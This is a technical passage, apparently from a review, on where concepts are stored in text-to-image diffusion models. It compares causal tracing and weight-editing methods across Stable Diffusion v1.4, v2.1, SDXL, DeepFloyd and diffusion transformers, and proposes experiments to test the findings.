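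Linear algebra gives another reason to doubt that the output matrix of self-attn-0 stores van Gogh separately. The matrix's outputs for any 768 linearly independent input vectors determine all 589,824 of its entries. In principle, an experimenter could therefore rebuild it from phrases that supply 768 such vectors and never mention the painter, and the rebuilt matrix would produce the same output for "van gogh" as the original. The same argument applies to the second matrix of an MLP, which needs 3,072 independent inputs, so the success of ReFACT doesn't prove that concepts are stored in the MLPs either.

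Relearning would be a better test of storage. After an edit, the experimenter could briefly train the model on a few of van Gogh's paintings, and do the same with a model never trained on his work. If the edited model learned the style much faster, that would mean it still held most of its original information about the style.

### An experiment across all 24 encoder layers

A single experiment could measure how well tracing predicts editing in Stable Diffusion and whether the answer depends on the edit rule.

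1. Choose 40 concepts that the unedited model draws reliably, divided among styles, objects and facts. Write 20 prompts for each concept and 20 unrelated prompts.
2. Trace every concept at the last subject token, restoring each of the 24 encoder layers in turn. Record the share of the lost score that each layer recovers, without a cut-off.
3. Edit every concept at each layer separately, under three rules: the DiffQuickFix formula, an optimized output as in ReFACT, and fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change. In self-attention layers, edit the output matrix. In MLPs, edit the second matrix.
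4. Tune the strength of each rule at each layer on separate concepts, allowing the same maximum damage to unrelated prompts. This prevents a badly chosen $\lambda$ from making a layer look impossible to edit.
5. Score the pictures with a classifier that does not use CLIP. A successful edit should make the old concept disappear and the intended replacement appear.

The optimized edits should target the right noise prediction from the U-Net, as EMCID does, rather than the right vector at the end marker. The U-Net takes the vector at every token as input, so edits to the last block can then affect the result.

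For concept $c$, layer $l$ and edit rule $r$, let $T_{c,l}$ be the tracing effect and $S_{c,l,r}$ the success of the edit. The analysis can then follow Hase and colleagues:

$$S_{c,l,r}=\beta_{l,r}+\gamma_r\,T_{c,l}+\text{error}$$

The term $\beta_{l,r}$ is the average success of rule $r$ at layer $l$. A positive $\gamma_r$ would mean that tracing a particular concept helps predict where to edit it, even when we already know which layers usually work. To test Basu and colleagues' broader claim, the experimenter should also average $T$ and $S$ over concepts and correlate the averages across the 24 layers, separately for each rule.

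If tracing finds good places to intervene in general, this correlation should be clearly positive under all three rules. If the layer-0 result is a product of DiffQuickFix, the correlation should be high for that rule and much lower for optimized edits. One layer alone could produce a high correlation, so the experimenter should recalculate it without self-attn-0. If the correlation then vanishes, the trace distinguishes that layer but gives no information about the other 23.

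The edits would produce 2,880 modified encoders and 115,200 pictures, and the trace would produce another 20,800 pictures. The total of 136,000 pictures, not counting those for tuning, is close to the number the original trace requires for one seed. ReFACT takes up to two minutes per edit, so its 960 edits would take at most about 32 hours on one graphics card.

A small addition to the experiment would be to edit self-attention layers 1 to 11 together with the DiffQuickFix formula, computing each layer's vectors after editing the layers before it. If this removed the style, the failure of the 11 single-layer edits would show only that editing one of those layers alone is not enough to remove it.

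## Repeating the trace and the edit on other models

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the trace on newer models for their 2024 paper. They found the single causal state seen in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 in Stable Diffusion v2.1 as well, but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd.

| Model | Text encoder | Attention in the encoder | Encoder trace | U-Net trace | Closed-form edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
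| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | CLIP ViT-L | Causal | Only self-attn-0 | Many causal layers | DiffQuickFix works |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | CLIP ViT-H | Causal | Only self-attn-0 | Many causal layers | DiffQuickFix fails on some facts, LocoEdit works |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-G | Causal | No single state | About 5% of layers causal | LocoEdit works |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | Two-way | No single state | No strong causal state | LocoEdit fails |

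### Stable Diffusion v2.1, SDXL and DeepFloyd

The encoder in v2.1 is larger than the one in v1.4, with vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 768. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues credit the original paper by Basu and colleagues for the finding that this larger encoder has a single causal state, so their paper is not independent evidence for it.

DiffQuickFix fails on some factual updates in v2.1, even though it edits the one layer that the trace identified as causal. The strength of the edit, set by $\lambda$, is a possible cause, because a value that suits v1.4 may be wrong for an encoder whose vectors have a different length.

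Like v1.4, v2.1 has many causal layers in its U-Net, but only about 5% of SDXL's U-Net layers are causal. The paper describes this distribution as "extremely sparse" in the main text but "slightly sparse" in an appendix caption. SDXL has 227 layers of the kinds that the team traced in v1.4, so 5% is about 11 layers if they counted the same kinds again.

A small share is partly expected in a deeper network. Where v1.4 has one self-attention, one cross-attention and one feed-forward layer, SDXL has up to ten of each in a row. Each layer may contribute less, so restoring one would then recover less. Restoring the ten as a group would make the comparison fairer. SDXL also has no attention layers on its finest grid, so the layer that restored style in v1.4 has no exact counterpart.

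LocoGen, which changes the prompt at a few cross-attention layers, still found small groups of controlling layers in all these models. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three layers starting at layer 45 control style and five starting at layer 15 control objects. In v2.1, the groups for style and objects start at layer 8, and the group for facts starts at layer 7. A model can therefore depend on a small group of layers for an attribute even if few or no layers pass the trace.

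The controlling layers in OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, are in the same positions as in v1.5. This suggests that fine-tuning does not move them much, though it is only one case. In DeepFloyd, the positions depend on the prompt. Three layers starting at layer 6 control who appears as the British monarch, while control over who appears as the US president starts at layer 12.

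### Whether one CLIP encoder explains the single state

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues conclude that a single state arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. Their results fit this rule, but the models differ in too many other ways for the results to establish it.

Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.1 both use one CLIP encoder with causal attention, and both have the single state even though their encoders differ in size and training. Changing those two things alone therefore does not always remove it. SDXL lacks the state, but its encoders also use causal attention, so two-way attention cannot be the reason. The number of encoders cannot explain DeepFloyd's result, because it has only one. The two models may lack the state for different reasons.

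"No single state" can also mean either that several layers pass or that none does. If several pass, the information is available in more places than in v1.4. If none does, the restoration may have been too small.

It may have been too small in SDXL because the U-Net there receives 2,048 numbers for each token, 768 from one encoder and 1,280 from the other. Restoring a layer in the smaller encoder can correct at most 37.5% of them, and the other encoder's output for "van gogh" stays corrupted. The trace could therefore fail even if each encoder, used alone, had a single state at self-attn-0. Restoring self-attn-0 in both encoders at once would test this.

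Noise on "van gogh" affects more tokens in DeepFloyd's T5 encoder than in CLIP. Every T5 token can attend to every other, so the noise changes the vector at "house" in the first block, whereas in CLIP it cannot reach earlier words. Restoring one layer at one token therefore leaves more of the corruption in place in T5. T5's embeddings may also differ in scale from CLIP's, in which case noise of the same size would have a different effect.

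A controlled test would change only the attention type. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise matching image generators with causal and two-way versions of CLIP, using 1.5 billion image-caption pairs. The two-way version followed prompts better and produced better images. They did not trace either model, but tracing such a pair would show whether causal attention produces the single state. Their CLIP encoders are in-house, so another team would probably have to train its own.

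SANA, a recent image generator, could help separate the effect of causal attention from that of CLIP's training, because it encodes prompts with one small language model that has causal attention. If this encoder also had a single causal state at the first self-attention layer, the explanation could not be specific to CLIP.

### Why the closed-form edit fails in DeepFloyd

LocoEdit changes how the controlling layers process a single text vector at the last subject token. The edits succeed in v1.5, v2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL, although removing a style lowers CLIPScore less in v2.1 and SDXL than in the other two. They are ineffective in DeepFloyd, even at the layers LocoGen selects for the particular prompt.

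Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute the failure to T5's two-way attention. They argue that with causal attention, the last subject token holds the crucial information about the attribute. In T5, tokens after the subject also contribute essential information, and editing one token's mapping does not remove their contribution.

This account is plausible but incomplete. In CLIP too, later tokens, especially the end marker, carry information about the subject, yet the edit works. Two-way attention adds that information to earlier tokens as well, such as "house" in "a house in the style of van gogh".

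The edit may also reach CLIP's later tokens indirectly, through overlaps between their vectors and the one at "gogh". Computing these overlaps in CLIP and T5 would show whether they differ enough to explain the result.

Evidence from FLUX.1-schnell complicates this account. When Kaplan, Toker and colleagues tested T5's vectors in that model, one or two of an item's own tokens were usually enough to generate the item. If DeepFloyd behaves the same way, the information may be concentrated in a token other than the last, and LocoEdit may be editing the wrong vector.

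An edit that uses every token would help to decide between these possibilities. Let $c_{ij}$ be the text vector at position $j$ of the $i$-th original prompt, and $c^*_{ij}$ the vector at the same position of its replacement, which needs the same number of tokens. For an original key or value matrix $W'$, the new matrix would minimize

$$\sum_{i}\sum_j \lVert Wc_{ij}-W'c^*_{ij}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2$$

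This edit still has a closed-form solution. If it removed the style where the one-token edit failed, editing each token separately could then show whether the information was spread across tokens or concentrated at a different one. The edit would probably do more damage to other pictures, because it would also change the mapping for vectors at ordinary words such as "house".

If the edit still failed, the cause would probably be something other than the choice of token. For example, DeepFloyd's cross-attention layers take keys and values from the image features as well as from the text, so image features that already contain the style could pass it on even after the text's contribution has changed.

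### Swapping prompts in a diffusion transformer

Many newer systems replace the U-Net with a *diffusion transformer*, which cuts the latent into patches and passes them through a stack of similar blocks at one resolution. It has no down-blocks, mid-block or up-blocks, so the pattern of causal layers in v1.4's U-Net has no direct equivalent.

Models also differ in how the prompt enters the network. PixArt-α uses cross-attention and gives every block the same text vectors, so an experimenter can replace the prompt at selected blocks much as LocoGen does. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use *joint attention*, in which text and image tokens attend to one another and both change from block to block. By block 10, the text vectors differ from the encoder's output, so replacing them with the encoder's output for another prompt would give the block the wrong kind of input.

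*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* uses two prompts that describe the same sign with different words on it. It runs the second prompt through the whole model and saves the text keys and values at each layer, then inserts them into a run with the first prompt, one layer at a time. Software reads the words on the sign in the resulting image.

The table shows the effect of swapping the layers with the strongest response. The score compares the letters in the picture with those in a given word. The score does not fall to zero because unrelated words share some letters.

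| Model | Layers swapped | Match with the original word | Match with the new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 of 70 | 0.354 → 0.194 | 0.206 → 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd | 1 of 22 | 0.554 → 0.260 | 0.244 → 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 | 0.544 → 0.266 | 0.231 → 0.333 |

In all three models, the swap nearly removes the original word, but the new word appears less reliably. If the new word's score can at best match the original word's starting score, the swap achieves about 80% of the possible gain in SDXL, 75% in DeepFloyd and 33% in Stable Diffusion 3. The one layer in Stable Diffusion 3 therefore seems necessary for the old word but not sufficient to write the new one clearly.

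The selected layers mainly pass on the word. When the inserted prompt described a different scene, DeepFloyd's picture still matched the original scene much better than the inserted one, with CLIP similarities of 0.721 and 0.465.

DeepFloyd's result is notable because the causal trace had found no strong state in its U-Net. The trace corrupts the subject with noise and tests general attributes, while the other experiment substitutes one word for another and tests lettering. Repeating the trace with substitution on objects and styles would show which difference matters.

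When prompts are swapped in v1.5, the text keys and values depend only on the words, but in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX the text vectors have already attended to the image through joint attention. Keys and values saved from another run may therefore contain features of that run's picture. The experimenter can avoid this by computing the keys and values from the current latent at each denoising step, although earlier blocks in that pass will still have mixed text with image features.

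### How concentrated concepts are in PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, searched for the blocks that matter for artists, celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. Their method first ranks blocks by how much the name's tokens contribute to the image tokens through attention. For image token $i$ and text token $j$, the contribution across $H$ attention heads is

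$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}W^{h}_{o}\Big\rVert$$

Here $\mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $v_j^h$ is the text token's value vector, and $W_o^h$ is the head's part of the output matrix. The sum measures how much the word adds to the image. This amount can be small even when the attention weight is large.

A block's large contribution to an image does not prove that the block is necessary, so the team then tested the top-ranked blocks by changing their prompt. They gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", and gave the other blocks "the Batman walking through a desert". If Batman disappeared from the image, the selected blocks were necessary for generating him.

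The important blocks were more concentrated in SANA than in PixArt-α. They also varied by concept. In FLUX, swapping the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than it removed animals. In PixArt-α, swapping four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the recognizable styles of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso's style required six to eight blocks and van Gogh's about 12.

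Van Gogh's style is the standard example in the work on v1.4, but in PixArt-α it is among the hardest to localize. Anyone who tested only his style would underestimate how concentrated most styles are in that model. In v1.5, changing two of the 16 cross-attention layers weakened his style. This suggests that his style is more localized in v1.5 than in PixArt-α, but the comparison is inexact because the two studies used different scores and cut-offs.

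In their FLUX experiment, Zarei and colleagues overwrite the text input to each selected block with the input from a separate run of the neutral prompt. If the neutral text then continues into the next block, a swap at block 5 also removes the name from block 6, which would make early blocks appear more important than they are. Changing only the text keys and values at block 5, and letting the original text vectors continue, would reduce this effect.

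In this study, Basu, Rezaei and Soheil Feizi extend their work from the LocoGen paper. They make their swaps in the image generator and do not test whether T5 or SANA's language model has a causal state like self-attn-0.

### Edits to language models that encode prompts

Some current systems encode the prompt with a language model or a *vision-language model*, which processes images as well as text. An edit to this model can change the text it generates without changing the images the system produces.

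Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, measured this gap in three unified models, which can both answer questions and generate pictures. In one example, they edited the model to describe apples as blue, then asked for a picture of an apple without naming a colour. They made 2,971 such edits to facts and visual properties and used a vision-language model to judge the pictures.

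The editing methods changed MLPs in the early and middle layers of the language model, a choice that follows the tracing results in GPT. The table gives the results for PMET, one of the three methods.

| Model | New answer in text | New fact in the picture | In the picture after writing it out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.18% | 9.71% | 28.32% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.30% | 18.51% | 19.29% |
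| OmniGen2 | 76.20% | 11.43% | 16.01% |

BLIP3o-4B's 18.51% was the best overall result in any model without the extra writing step. The text measure is lenient because it checks only the first token of the answer, but this probably doesn't explain most of such a large gap.

Gao and colleagues describe success in text as only weakly predictive of changes in pictures. Their results show a large gap between the success rates in text and in pictures more clearly than they show a weak relationship. Across the nine combinations of model and editing method, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.67. But with PMET, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2 have almost the same success rate in text, and BLIP3o-4B's edits appear in pictures much more often. Nine averages are too few to show how strong the relationship is. Comparing individual edits would show whether those that succeed in text are also more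 likely to succeed in pictures.

In the writing step, the edited model first describes what the picture should show, and the image generator receives that description with the prompt. In Ovis-U1, this increased the shift in the generator's average text vector from 0.018 to 0.154 in cosine distance. This suggests that the new fact was available to the language model, but that little of it reached the image generator through an ordinary prompt.

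A related problem appears in Qwen-Image-Edit, which edits pictures according to written instructions. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (Baron, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 200 crowded scenes. When the editor's vision-language model answered in text, it located the target object correctly in 89.0% of cases, but the full system edited the right object and nothing else in only 57.5%.

Baron and colleagues then trained small networks to predict the location from each layer of the vision-language model. The middle layers gave much better predictions than the final layer, the only one Qwen-Image-Edit passes to the image generator. The best layer also changed with the prompt. The system found the right object more often when they supplied the recovered location as an extra input, which is stronger evidence than the predictions.

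In tracing, restoring a layer that holds the relevant information may still fail to recover the image, because little of that information reaches the layer that the image generator uses. Averaging over prompts could also hide a causal state that occurs in different layers for different prompts.

### What to re-test on a new model

An experimenter should repeat at least five parts of the work before using self-attn-0, or any other layer chosen from v1.4, on a different model.

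1. List every route from the prompt to the picture. SDXL, for example, also sends a summary vector from its larger encoder to the ResNet layers, so changing the prompt at all 70 cross-attention layers would still leave one route open.
2. Choose the noise and the cut-off again for the new model, and compare noise with substitution.
3. Start with a large restoration and reduce it. Restoring all the text inputs that the image generator receives should reproduce the clean picture exactly. After that check, restore one encoder, then one layer at every token, and finally one layer at one token. The stage at which recovery fails shows what the model needs.
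4. Remove the attribute as well as restoring it, using several artists or objects so that an unusual case such as van Gogh does not determine the result.
5. Try the edit at several layers, then score the pictures. A changed text answer or encoder vector is not enough.

A full trace of SDXL on the original 1,344 captions would take 426,048 pictures per seed, more than three times as many as for v1.4. SDXL's U-Net and two text encoders have 315 layers of the relevant kinds, so each caption needs 317 pictures, including the clean and corrupted ones. A pilot with 40 captions would need 12,680.

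These tests cover only attributes that the prompt names. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied choices that the prompt leaves open, such as the gender of "a photo of a person". In Stable Diffusion v1.5, they predicted these choices more accurately from self-attention layers than from cross-attention layers. Adjusting two to four self-attention layers reduced the gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087, on a scale where 0 means the proportions match the target. Changing the prompt at cross-attention layers could miss such a mechanism, so anyone who wants to alter a new model's defaults should also test its self-attention layers.
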